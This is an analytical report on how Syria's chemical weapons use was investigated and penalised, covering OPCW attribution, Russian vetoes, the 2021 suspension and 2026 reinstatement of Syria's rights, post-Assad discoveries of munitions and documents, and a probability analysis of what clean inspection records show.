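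It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One hit the roof of the apartment building without going all the way through, ruptured, and quickly filled the building with chlorine. The other broke through the roof of an uninhabited building. It ruptured only partly and leaked slowly, mildly affecting the first people to reach it.

The IIT could not visit Douma or examine the cylinders, which Syria had reported destroyed in 2021, so it had to rely on samples from 2018, images and witness statements. Its case is still considerably stronger than Henderson's, because the IIT commissioned physical trials as well as simulations and combined them with chemical and medical evidence that does not depend on how a cylinder bends when it hits concrete. The claim that the scene was faked would also require an explanation for the 43 bodies.

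### Syria's and Russia's objections

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. When the IIT blamed it for the attack on Saraqib, the foreign ministry dismissed the charge as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Syria argued that armed groups had an interest in faking attacks to turn world opinion against the government. Syria and Russia also argued that chemical weapons would have been militarily and politically useless to the Syrian army.

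The IIT accepted that rebels might have had a motive to stage an attack. It investigated accusations it had heard against specific people, but found nothing connecting those people to the attacks on Ltamenah.

The military situation in March 2017 does not support the argument that chemical weapons were useless. Rebels had captured up to a dozen villages and come within five kilometres of Hama, and they could fire rockets at the city's airbase. A military expert told the IIT that chemical attacks would fit a strategy of terrorising fighters and civilians, putting hospitals out of action and making people feel unsafe even behind the front line. The three attacks on Ltamenah hit a hospital and areas close to the front.

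The IIT repeatedly asked Syria for evidence to support its claims. Syria refused to recognise the team and did not reply to its December 2021 request for information about Douma. In January 2022, the Secretariat asked Russia for concrete information. Russia supplied no further evidence and replied that the Conference had exceeded its powers by creating the IIT, and that members therefore had no duty to help the team.

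Russia's legal argument is not very persuasive. The Convention allows the Conference to decide on any matter related to the treaty, and its rules for investigating alleged use already require inspectors to report information that might identify the origin of the weapons.

The finding on Khan Shaykhun came from the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council, including Russia, had voted unanimously to create. Russia's argument about the IIT would therefore not affect that finding, even if it were correct.

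## Responding to the breach: vetoes, air strikes and suspended rights

Investigators could show that Syria had used sarin it was not supposed to have, but only other governments could penalise it. Over four years, they tried sanctions, missile strikes, a new investigative team, a 90-day deadline and the suspension of Syria's voting rights. Assad's government still did not give a full account of its programme.

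By 2017 a full declaration of Syria's chemical weapons would have been dangerous for Assad, because it would have shown where the sarin dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun came from and so confirmed a war crime. Outside pressure could persuade him to make one only if withholding it became more dangerous.

### Vetoes in the Security Council

In 2013 the Security Council promised to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. It repeated the threat in March 2015, in a resolution condemning the use of chlorine. By October 2016 the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Council had created, had blamed the government for three chlorine attacks, so according to its findings the condition for those measures had been met.

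In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions. Their draft would have frozen the assets of 11 Syrian commanders and officials and ten organisations, and banned the sale of helicopters to the Syrian armed forces. It won nine votes, just enough to pass without a veto, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia argued that the evidence was inadequate and that sanctions would damage the peace talks in Geneva.

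Russia vetoed five more drafts on chemical weapons in Syria over the next 14 months:

| Date | What the draft would have done | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Impose sanctions over the chlorine attacks | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack and demand Syria's flight logs | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the Mechanism for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
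| 16 November 2017 | Renew the Mechanism for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew the Mechanism for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 April 2018 | Create a new body to name perpetrators | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia blocked renewal of the Mechanism in October, two days before the Mechanism was due to report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia said it wanted to read the report first. The Mechanism blamed Syria in the report, and Russia then blocked renewal twice more.

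The vetoes made the threat of 2013 worthless, because they showed Assad that Russia would protect him even when the Council's own investigators had found against him. They also left investigators without access, because Syria, which had cooperated with the Mechanism to some extent, refused to deal with the OPCW team that replaced it. At a later Council meeting covered by UN Press, the US representative said Assad's government had used chemical weapons at least 50 times since joining the Convention.

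### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, two US warships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, the suspected origin of the attack. The United States acted without the Security Council's approval. President Trump said the purpose was to prevent and deter the spread and use of chemical weapons. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within about a day.

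On 14 April 2018, a week after the chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three targets. One was the Scientific Studies and Research Centre's branch at Barzah. The other two were at Him Shinshar, near Homs, where the Americans believed Syria kept chemical weapons and equipment. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes, but when Russia proposed a resolution condemning them, only three of the 15 members voted for it.

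The strikes may have discouraged some attacks. The Mechanism and its successor, the IIT, have not attributed any sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun to the government, or any chlorine attack after Douma. This pattern is suggestive but weak evidence of deterrence, because the two bodies ruled on only 13 incidents between them, and by the summer of 2018 the government had retaken the Damascus suburbs and had less need of chlorine there. Investigators have also not finished examining the later allegations. In March 2026, the OPCW was still seeking information about a device linked to an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh in May 2019.

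The strikes were badly suited to getting Syria to correct its declaration. They punished the use of chemical weapons, so Assad could avoid further strikes by leaving his sarin in storage. Striking Barzah, which OPCW inspectors were already supposed to visit twice a year, may even have discouraged openness. A Syrian official could reasonably have concluded that declaring another laboratory would identify it as a target for the next attack.

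### The challenge inspection nobody requested

The allies could have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, the course that *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recommends. A request has to specify a location, and the allies knew the locations precisely enough to bomb them. The article also questions the choice of one of the three targets.

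Russia could not have vetoed the request, and Syria never had close to the 31 Executive Council votes it would have needed to stop the inspection. When the Council voted on Syria's conduct in July 2020, three members sided with Syria.

Several things help explain why governments still held back:

- **They already had a similar power.** Since 2013 they had been able to name suspect sites, and had reportedly held back to avoid a standoff with Damascus. A challenge inspection would have caused the same standoff, more publicly.
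- **Inspectors might have found nothing.** Chemicals in tanks or on trucks can be gone in one night, and Syria could have had up to five days before it had to admit the team. Assad could then have cited a clean result against every other accusation.
- **A request could have exposed intelligence.** Naming a building tells the other side that someone has been watching it, or has talked.
- **The inspectors would have been in danger.** In April 2018 gunmen fired on a UN security team that was checking whether OPCW inspectors could safely enter Douma.
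- **Nobody had done it before.** In the Convention's first two decades no member demanded a challenge inspection of any other, and each year without one made the first a bigger diplomatic step. In a policy paper the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to "establish a precedent".

The danger to inspectors was a serious objection and could have ruled out many sites at many times. The fear of finding nothing is less convincing. Satellites could have watched the site during those five days, and a convoy leaving at night would itself have been evidence. Refusing entry would have been a clear breach by Syria that did not depend on interpreting soil samples. A clean result at Him Shinshar would have embarrassed the governments that requested the inspection, but it would not have explained the missing bombs or the undeclared agents that inspectors had detected elsewhere. It would probably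 have been worth the risk to request an inspection of at least one site that the allies considered important enough to bomb.

### Naming the perpetrators by majority vote

After the Mechanism's mandate ran out, Western governments took the question of blame to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. The Trench describes the special session of the Conference in June 2018 as a response to Russia's veto. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Britain and 11 other countries requested the session in a letter of 29 May, and that more than 64 states approved the request within days. Britain had its own reason to lead, because a former Russian spy had been poisoned on British soil a few months earlier, as a Reuters report in The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) recalls.

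The Conference voted on the British draft on 27 June. Five attempts to amend it failed. SIPRI gives the result of the vote on the draft as 82 in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count in the Conference, so the draft needed 71 votes to pass. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those that voted against it.

The decision (C-SS-4/DEC.3) bypassed the veto and led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), but the team did not issue its first report until April 2020, three years after the attacks on Ltamenah that it described.

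Members could have put formal pressure on Syria before that report. In November 2016, the Executive Council had the Mechanism's findings on three chlorine attacks. It responded by putting the Syrian programme on the agenda of every regular session until it could determine that the whole programme was gone. It could have set a deadline then, with suspension of Syria's rights to follow in 2017, although Syria's critics might not have found enough votes.

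### The 90-day deadline

The Council finally set a deadline on 9 July 2020, in a decision that France had proposed (EC-94/DEC.2). Syria had 90 days to do three things:

1. Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah in March 2017.
2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, sarin ingredients and chlorine meant for use as a weapon, along with production and other related facilities.
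3. Resolve every outstanding issue with its initial declaration.

The motion passed by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. It needed 28 votes however many members abstained, so it had only one to spare, though The Trench calls the result a large majority. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

China's *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) objected that some states had forced through the 2018 decision by a vote. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a senior Chinese official said the new decision was "based on a flawed 'investigation'". The complaint about voting is weak, because the Convention provides for votes when members cannot agree.

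To meet the first demand, Syria would have had to admit that it made and used the sarin at Ltamenah, which it had always denied. Assad was never likely to confess to a war crime to keep Syria's vote at the OPCW. The admission could have helped prosecutors, and the Council offered nothing in return except an end to the proceedings. The third demand was also partly out of Syria's hands, since the Secretariat decided when an issue was resolved. The Council was still right to make all three demands, because the Convention already required Syria to declare everything.

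On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed any of the measures. The Council had also ordered inspections connected with the Ltamenah attacks, but in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

### Suspension in April 2021

On 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights under Article XII of the Convention. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, give the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. France led the effort with the support of 46 states. The motion needed 68 votes, so it passed even though fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted for it. This was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997.

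According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost three rights:

- to vote in the Conference and the Council
- to stand for election to the Council
- to hold office in either body or in the groups under them

Syria would regain its suspended rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures from July 2020. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) points out that during the suspension Syria remained a member with all of its duties and could still attend meetings and circulate documents.

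The suspension was a very light penalty. Syria's single vote had not stopped the Conference from acting in 2018 and could not have done so in 2021, and Russia, China and Iran could still argue its case in the Council. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", although it did show other governments that the Conference would not ignore a breach.

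Supporters of the suspension hoped it would encourage Syria to cooperate, but Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that it had "the opposite effect". The timing of the long dispute over visas, which began within weeks of the vote, fits that conclusion. The suspension may have worsened Syria's treatment of the inspectors, but it cannot explain obstruction that started years earlier, since Syria had already sent evidence to a smelter by 2019.

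It also left the OPCW with few other penalties to threaten. In November 2023 the Conference recommended that members restrict sales of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, but each government could decide whether to do so. Only the Security Council could make such measures binding, and Russia could still veto them there.

Suspending Syria's rights earlier would probably have achieved no more. The threat of American strikes swayed Assad in 2013 because it endangered his hold on power, and the OPCW could do nothing comparable. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 were more forceful than a suspension, but they were brief, and the governments that ordered them tied them to chemical attacks, not to Syria's declaration.

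### Reinstatement in July 2026

Assad fell in December 2024 without meeting any of the three demands. His successors let inspectors into undeclared sites and gave them documents, but could not quickly complete an account that the old government had spent 11 years obstructing. Under the 2021 terms, Syria's new government would have remained without a vote until every outstanding issue was resolved.

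OPCW members changed the terms for restoring Syria's rights in two steps. In October 2025 the Executive Council adopted a proposal from Qatar on destroying any chemical weapons found. The decision, the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), also encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference's decision C-30/DEC.8 authorised the Council to restore those rights "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Syria had previously needed to complete every required measure first, but the Council could now use its own judgement.

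The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 66 co-sponsors besides Qatar. On 24 May, the Director-General had reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June, but 19 of the 26 outstanding issues remained open at the end of that month, according to Abdulghany.

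*Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW explained the decision by a "significant change in circumstances". Syria had been suspended because its government used chemical weapons and refused to account for them. The new authorities had done neither, and were helping inspectors find what Assad had hidden. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) describes the restored vote as a reward for that help. The Convention also gives the decision some support. Article XII allows a suspension to last until a state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations, which can be read to mean that the state must be doing the work but need not have finished it. The Conference had chosen the stricter condition of completion in 2021, when it had good reason to distrust the government in Damascus.

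Several governments that welcomed the decision still raised reservations at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. Greece was concerned that the 19 open issues might involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Britain, a co-sponsor, called the reinstatement an important step but not the end of the task.

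Russia also joined the consensus, but for its own reasons. Its representative told the same meeting that the issues could have been settled much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith. He also doubted that the newly found weapons belonged to Assad's government, since armed groups had held much of the country. His doubts are hard to credit because the finds by then included M4000 bombs, a type that munitions specialists believe only Syria built. He made a stronger argument, about precedent, against the special rules for fast destruction that the Council had adopted in October 2025.

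The same worry applies to the reinstatement. The Conference recorded that its decision set no precedent, but the next government to face suspension will know that members can relax their conditions before they are met. It will also know that Syria benefited by overthrowing the people who had broken the rules, which gives a ruler in Assad's position little hope of the same treatment.

Restoring Syria's vote gave up very little leverage because the suspension had achieved so little. The new government still had to declare and destroy everything, and the decision did not affect the criminal liability of anyone involved in the attacks. Waiting until all 19 issues were resolved would have penalised the officials who were opening the archives for their predecessors' secrecy, and some gaps may never close if the records and the people who kept them are gone. The Council was right to reinstate Syria,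 although it would have been better to set the steps that justified the decision as conditions in advance, so that "any progress" had a definite meaning.

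## What inspectors found after the fall of the Assad government

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that President Ahmed al-Sharaa's new government pledged to help the OPCW resolve the outstanding issues. The new government had no reason to protect the old government's secrets, but it did not know many of them. Inspectors and Syrian officials therefore had to search for the rest of the programme together, using old records, interviews and visits to suspected sites.

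### Air strikes and the first visits

Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites soon after the government collapsed, about three months before OPCW inspectors began visiting them. It said it wanted to keep the weapons away from extremists. That was a reasonable fear, but bombing a store makes it very hard to establish what was in it. Turkey's representative told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the strikes could also have released hazardous material and destroyed evidence of past attacks, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

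Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, went to Damascus on 8 February 2025. The president and the foreign minister promised him full cooperation. The first two teams followed in March and April and visited a dozen sites in and around the capital, including key facilities of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In April they took samples and met the centre's new director.

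Fighting in the region repeatedly interrupted the work. In July 2025 Syria asked, through Qatar, for a special meeting of the Executive Council about events that had disrupted the OPCW's activities. Two months later, the UK government's *This is a window of opportunity* (2025) said that Israeli military action had delayed OPCW deployments. Syria's ambassador to the UN, Ibrahim Olabi, said in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had at times completely halted search and destruction operations. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that the Israeli military did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

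### More than a hundred further locations

By the time Assad fell, Syria had declared 26 locations linked to its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved.

The Secretariat's figure of 100 covers places that may have played some part in the programme, and is not a count of hidden stockpiles. Many may turn out to be empty or irrelevant, but even a small share of them could add substantially to a list of 26.

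By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former programme staff. The Secretariat thought Syria might have to declare at least four of these locations, and planned further work there before deciding.

At that rate, visiting the rest would take another five or six years. Syria has tried to speed this up by assessing some sites itself. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, a Syrian diplomatic mission said the government had facilitated visits to 32 suspected sites and submitted its own evaluations of 14 others. These evaluations could help inspectors decide where to go first, but they cannot replace inspectors' visits because they are also declarations by the state.

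Under Assad, the Declaration Assessment Team worked mostly from Syria's own declaration. By March 2026 the OPCW had begun a "comprehensive reassessment" of the whole programme, including a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. Syria still has to make the declaration, but the inventory would let the Secretariat compare it with a list of its own, which the Secretariat lacked in 2013.

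### Buried barrels

Ordinary sampling produced the first positive laboratory results. In September 2025, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council that samples from one Syrian site contained evidence of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*.

In August 2025 inspectors sampled deteriorated barrels they had found buried. Laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. On 11 January 2026 inspectors took four more samples from the barrels, and these indicated a second warfare agent. The OPCW sent Syria the second set of results in May. Its report does not name either agent or the location, and it does not estimate how much the barrels held.

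The barrels are stronger evidence than the traces inspectors had previously found in soil and equipment, because the agent was still in a container. But the barrels could contain waste from research or a failed batch, and their condition suggests nobody was keeping them ready for use.

The barrels' age also matters legally, because the convention exempts weapons buried before 1977. If Syria buried the barrels later, and their contents count as chemical weapons, Assad's government should have declared them in 2013.

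### Thirty-seven boxes of documents

The Assad government had told inspectors for years that many of the programme's records did not exist or were inaccessible. On 15 January 2026 the new authorities gave the Secretariat's team in Damascus 34 sealed boxes of documents, and on 4 March they gave it three more. The OPCW put the total at more than 50,000 pages. In June Syria's representative told the Security Council that the total had passed 60,000 pages, after inspectors found thousands more in May.

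Documents like these could help with the material balance. The production logs, purchase orders and transfer notes were not written to answer the OPCW's questions. If a log records how much of a sarin ingredient a plant made in a given year, inspectors can compare that with the amount Syria declared. They can also check one office's papers against another's, which would make a forgery hard to hide.

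The Secretariat has to register every document separately and compare it with the 19 open issues, and it says few people have the expertise to do this. Even reading every document might not resolve all the issues, since officers can falsify production figures or leave secret work out of the files.

### The missing cylinders

Some evidence went missing despite the new government's cooperation. Inspectors visited locations in the Aleppo area from 27 to 29 January 2026. In connection with those visits, Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location that the Secretariat had been told about. The army command opened an investigation, and Syria passed on its preliminary findings.

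In September 2026, China's representative told the Security Council about the "unauthorized destruction" of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons, apparently the same incident. He urged Syria to keep officials with no role in the work away from suspicious material.

The loss of these 75 cylinders could hamper the investigation of chlorine attacks, in which a cylinder can be important evidence, as at Kafr Zeita. They might have been ordinary industrial cylinders, but inspectors can no longer examine them to find out.

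This loss resembles earlier cases, in which Assad's officers sent remains to a smelter and Syria reported two Douma cylinders destroyed. However, the new government reported and investigated the loss, and nothing made public so far suggests that it was trying to hide anything. Careless disposal seems more likely. Either way, the declaration now has a gap that may be impossible to fill.

### The munitions found in May 2026

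OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 after credible threats against several locations in the country, and the organisation suspended its work. When conditions improved, it sent a team to several high-priority undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. The team arrived in early May and was still working when the Secretariat announced the team's findings.

The team found munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several of these sites. It also found thousands of pages of documents, along with chemicals and related equipment, which the Secretariat had not yet finished analysing.

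Nakamitsu told the Security Council on 4 June that the rockets were the type used in the August 2013 Ghouta attack, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

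Syrian officials gave more detail about some of the finds than the OPCW did:

| Subject | What the OPCW reported in May | What Syrian officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | "Dozens", including bombs and rockets | More than 70 |
| Chemicals | Chemicals and equipment, still under analysis | Ingredients for sarin |
| Sites | More than 20 visited since March 2025 | 32 visits since the change of government |
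| Arrests | Outside its remit | 18 suspects detained |

The two accounts are compatible. "Dozens" could easily mean more than 70, and the OPCW does not normally name a chemical before its laboratories have finished their analysis. Syria later declared a chemical used to make nerve agents, which fits what its officials had said. Nakamitsu attributed the discovery to an OPCW team working with the government's support, while Syria's representative emphasised the leading role of Syrian experts.

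The 18 detainees include senior military, political and technical officials, according to Reuters. In September Olabi said Syria was preparing the first court hearing. The arrests could help the search for the rest of the programme, because some of the suspects may know where weapons are. But they could also hinder it, since suspects who expect to stand trial for their part in a gas attack have good reason to say nothing.

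### Which earlier suspicions the finds confirm

The clearest result concerns the bombs found in May 2026, which the US representative at the Security Council identified as M4000s. Specialists had identified the same type of bomb at Ltamenah, but Assad's government claimed to have had no chemical M4000s after 1 November 2013. If the representative was right, that claim was false, and the evidence against it no longer depends on interpreting fragments.

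The newly found bombs may also include some of the 2,000 aerial bombs that Syria said it had converted and then used or destroyed. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs. Even if all 42 came from the 2,000, about 98 per cent of the 2,000 would remain unexplained. Syria may have used most of them, as it claimed, or more may be in another store. The discovery makes a second store more plausible but does not indicate how large it might be.

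Assad's government never had to account for the short-range rocket types used at Ghouta, another old gap in its declaration. The US representative said the newly found rockets were "Volcano" rockets, similar to those that carried sarin there. Syria should therefore have declared them from the beginning.

The finds explain less about the chemicals that most worried the Secretariat, such as the undiluted agent in the storage containers and the 85 tonnes that Syria said its researchers had used up. The chemical Syria declared in June 2026 shows that some nerve agent ingredients remained, but the OPCW and the UN have not reported finding a large stock of finished agent.

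That is roughly what one would expect of a programme that relied on binary sarin, since a hidden reserve would be mostly empty bombs and drums of ingredients. Some of it may also have been used in the attacks of 2017. The largest quantities may never have existed, and may instead have been errors or inventions in the old government's paperwork.

Russia's representative advised the Council in June to "cool their ardour" until someone had properly examined the finds. His call for verification was reasonable. The Syrian statement that Rudaw reported gave no exact locations, so outsiders can't easily determine who controlled each site during the war. But the M4000s are hard to reconcile with Russia's suggestion that the weapons might have belonged to armed groups.

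### Decision EC-110/DEC.1 on destroying weapons where they are found

In October 2025, the Executive Council had prepared for discoveries like these. Under the Convention's usual procedure, the state stores what it has declared, and the Council considers the plans for destroying it. This suits a government with secure depots, but inspectors in Syria might find leaking barrels that nobody could safely move, in a place the army could not guard.

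Decision EC-110/DEC.1, which Qatar proposed on Syria's behalf, allows for faster destruction in such exceptional cases. The text published by the OPCW sets out roughly the following steps:

1. Syria consults the Secretariat and determines that dangerous conditions prevent it from storing or handling the weapons securely, and that it can safely destroy them on the spot.
2. Syria declares the weapons, and the Secretariat verifies the declaration.
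3. The two agree on a plan for destruction and a plan for verification. They must promptly notify the Council but do not need its approval.
4. Syria destroys the weapons under the Secretariat's verification.

The plans have to protect people and the environment and take account of the need to preserve evidence of chemical attacks. Preserving evidence could be hard, because a leaking barrel may endanger a village and also be the best evidence of what a plant produced. Inspectors would have to take their samples, photographs and measurements before anyone destroyed the barrel, since they could not collect more evidence from it afterwards.

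In the same decision, the Council ended the compulsory twice-yearly inspections of the research centre's branches at Barzah and Jamrayah, though the Secretariat may still inspect them when it sees fit. It also renamed its agenda item on Syria, which now refers to "Remnants of the Assad-Era Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme". The new title separates the present government from the weapons, but Syria is still legally required to declare and destroy them.

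The Council adopted the decision by consensus, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Welcomes OPCW's Executive Council Adoption* (2025). North Press Agency's *TOPCW approves accelerated closure of Syrian chemical weapons file* reports that Russia's envoy backed efforts to close the Syrian file and stressed strict adherence to the Convention. By September 2026 Russia was much more critical, and told the Security Council that the decision risked setting a dangerous precedent. It also objected to the Breath of Freedom Task Force, a Syrian-led group through which several governments help with the search, because the group works outside the OPCW.

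Russia's concern about precedent has some basis, because a future government with something to hide might want to use a procedure that lets it destroy weapons quickly without the Council's approval. The decision guards against this fairly well by requiring the Secretariat to verify the declaration and agree to the plans first. It also includes a statement that it sets no precedent. The greater risk in Syria is probably that weapons disappear before anyone declares them, as the 75 cylinders did.

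In late May 2026 the Secretariat and Syria were still discussing how fast destruction would work in practice.

### Forty-two empty bombs

Syria moved the bombs found in May to storage and destroyed them under plans that the Council had approved in the usual way, without needing the fast procedure.

In July 2026 the Council approved agreements for verifying two storage sites, one in Homs and one at al-Qutayfah, 37 kilometres north of Damascus. It also approved a detailed plan for verifying destruction at al-Qutayfah. In August inspectors checked the inventory there, confirmed that it matched Syria's recent declarations and verified the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

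The OPCW classed the empty bombs as Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and related equipment. The US representative described both the bombs and the rockets as empty. They still counted as chemical weapons, and with sarin ingredients nearby, the air force could have made them usable. Destroying them, however, required only mechanical work.

Olabi told the Security Council on 3 September that Syria had begun to destroy "some of the chemical materials" found in the country. Nakamitsu was more specific in her briefing that day, mentioning only the 42 bombs. Neither reported that anyone had destroyed the nerve agent ingredient, which presents a harder technical problem. Denmark's representative said the Syrian military had found more precursors and other material since June, so the amount awaiting destruction may have grown.

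On 23 November Syria's minister for emergencies and disaster management, Raed al-Saleh, told the OPCW's annual Conference that Syria had destroyed a "first chemical missile" under the Secretariat's verification. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, an article by Syria's state news agency, reports that he called this a historic turning point and showed the delegates a piece of the weapon (Shatta, 2026).

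It is unclear what this weapon was. The 42 bombs were not missiles, and Syria had destroyed them three months earlier. The Arabic word for "missile" also means "rocket", so al-Saleh may have been referring to one of the Volcano rockets found in May. The US representative had already said in September that inspectors were in Syria to verify the destruction of rockets as well as bombs. But the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, addressed the Conference a day after al-Saleh and, according to Ibrahim's report for the state agency, described the destruction of the 42 bombs as the only one verified. The OPCW has not described the missile, so the only evidence for the claim is Syria's own statement.

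Dallafior also reported that in early November a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. She had visited Damascus shortly before the Conference, and Syrian ministers had agreed with her team to work faster.

### An amended declaration, still incomplete

Syria has corrected parts of its declaration but has not yet replaced it with a complete one. In June 2026 it declared:

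- one additional production facility, which brings the total to 28
- a chemical used to make nerve agents
- empty chemical munitions
- two storage facilities

The new government used the two storage facilities to hold what it had found, so they are not further evidence of Assad's concealment. Only the production facility adds to the list of places where the old programme operated. The Secretariat had also identified at least four visited locations that Syria might have to declare, so further amendments are likely.

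The August inventory check showed only that the new entries it covered were correct. Whether the declaration is now complete depends on the roughly 100 other locations and the 19 issues still open in September.

The Council had restored Syria's voting rights in July despite these gaps. Inspectors had suspected that Assad's officials knew the answers and withheld them. The present officials seem willing to answer but often lack the information.

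### The limits of what Syria can still establish

Funding has become less of a problem. By April 2026, governments had given or promised €64.3 million to the OPCW's trust fund for its Syrian missions. The US representative said in September that the fund covered the expected costs for 2026 and 2027.

Syria's own capacity is a more serious constraint. In November 2025, the Secretariat sent Council members an assessment of what the country lacked, including equipment for reaching sites safely, facilities for storing and moving chemicals, and trained people to handle them. It warned that untrained staff could cause accidents or break the chain of custody. In May 2026, the Secretariat was still waiting for Syria's written response. Britain has committed nearly $9.5 million to Syrian-led destruction work, separately from its contribution to the OPCW fund. The Breath of Freedom Task Force provides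 technical help.

Outside help can do less to improve security. The Secretariat had to postpone all the interviews and field visits it had planned from late February to April 2026 for its investigations of chemical attacks. Colombia's representative said in September that conditions were still delaying some visits. Each delay leaves suspected sites exposed to looting, air strikes and scrap clearance by well-meaning officials. In December 2025 and again in later notes, the Secretariat asked Syria to protect those sites and keep any documents and computers found there.

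A Syrian envoy has suggested that a fully accurate declaration may be impossible, and he is probably right. Assad's officers had the remains of destroyed munitions melted down, Israeli aircraft hit some of the suspected sites, and 75 cylinders disappeared. The army may have converted some of the 2,000 bombs without recording it, in which case even full cooperation could not produce the records. The people who knew what happened may be dead or abroad.

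The Secretariat could close some of the remaining issues by agreeing on a documented range. For the bombs, Syria could declare every one it finds, list those whose destruction or use the records confirm, and give a number for the rest, explaining why it cannot trace them. That would be less satisfying than a balanced account, but more useful than a precise figure invented to close the file. The Secretariat should accept such an answer only after inspectors have searched the likely sites and read the archive. Russia and China want the Syrian file closed soon, but if the OPCW closes it before that work is finished, it could again certify a list that omits a store of weapons.

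## What a clean inspection record shows

By mid-2014, inspectors had visited nearly all of Syria's declared sites and found largely what Syria had said was there. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the declaration was incomplete should have barely changed that estimate afterwards.

### Why visits to declared sites barely change the odds

Suppose 200 countries have each declared their chemical weapons. Half have listed everything, and the other half are hiding some. Inspectors visit every declared site in all 200 countries.

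In this example, all 200 countries pass inspection, including the 100 that are hiding weapons, because the stores each country declared match its paperwork. The probability that any one of them is hiding weapons therefore stays at 50 per cent after the inspections.

Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds of concealment by this ratio:

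chance of a clean result if the country is hiding weapons ÷ chance of a clean result if it is honest

Honest and cheating governments are both very likely to pass inspections at declared sites, so a clean record there hardly changes the odds that a government is cheating. It may lower them a little, because a cheating government can make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 200 countries were cheating, and inspectors caught one cheat in ten through mistakes at declared sites. Of the 190 countries with clean records, 90 would still be cheats, or 47 per cent. Syria did make such mistakes, and residues at its declared plants led to several of the outstanding issues.

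### Twenty visits to a hundred suspected sites

Now give the inspectors a list of 100 suspected sites in each country. In the dishonest countries, five of the 100 hold weapons. The inspectors choose 20 at random, and for the moment they always find weapons if they visit a site that has them. Their chance of finding at least one store is:

1 − C(95,20) / C(100,20) ≈ 0.68

There are C(100,20) ways to choose 20 sites out of 100, and C(95,20) of them miss all five stores. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of finding nothing, about 32 per cent. As a rough check, each store has an 80 per cent chance of not being visited, and 0.8 to the fifth power is about 33 per cent.

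The inspectors would therefore catch 68 of the 100 dishonest countries and miss 32. Those 32 would have the same clean record as the 100 honest countries, so 32 of the 132 countries with clean records would be hiding weapons. A clean record lowers the probability of concealment from 50 to about 24 per cent.

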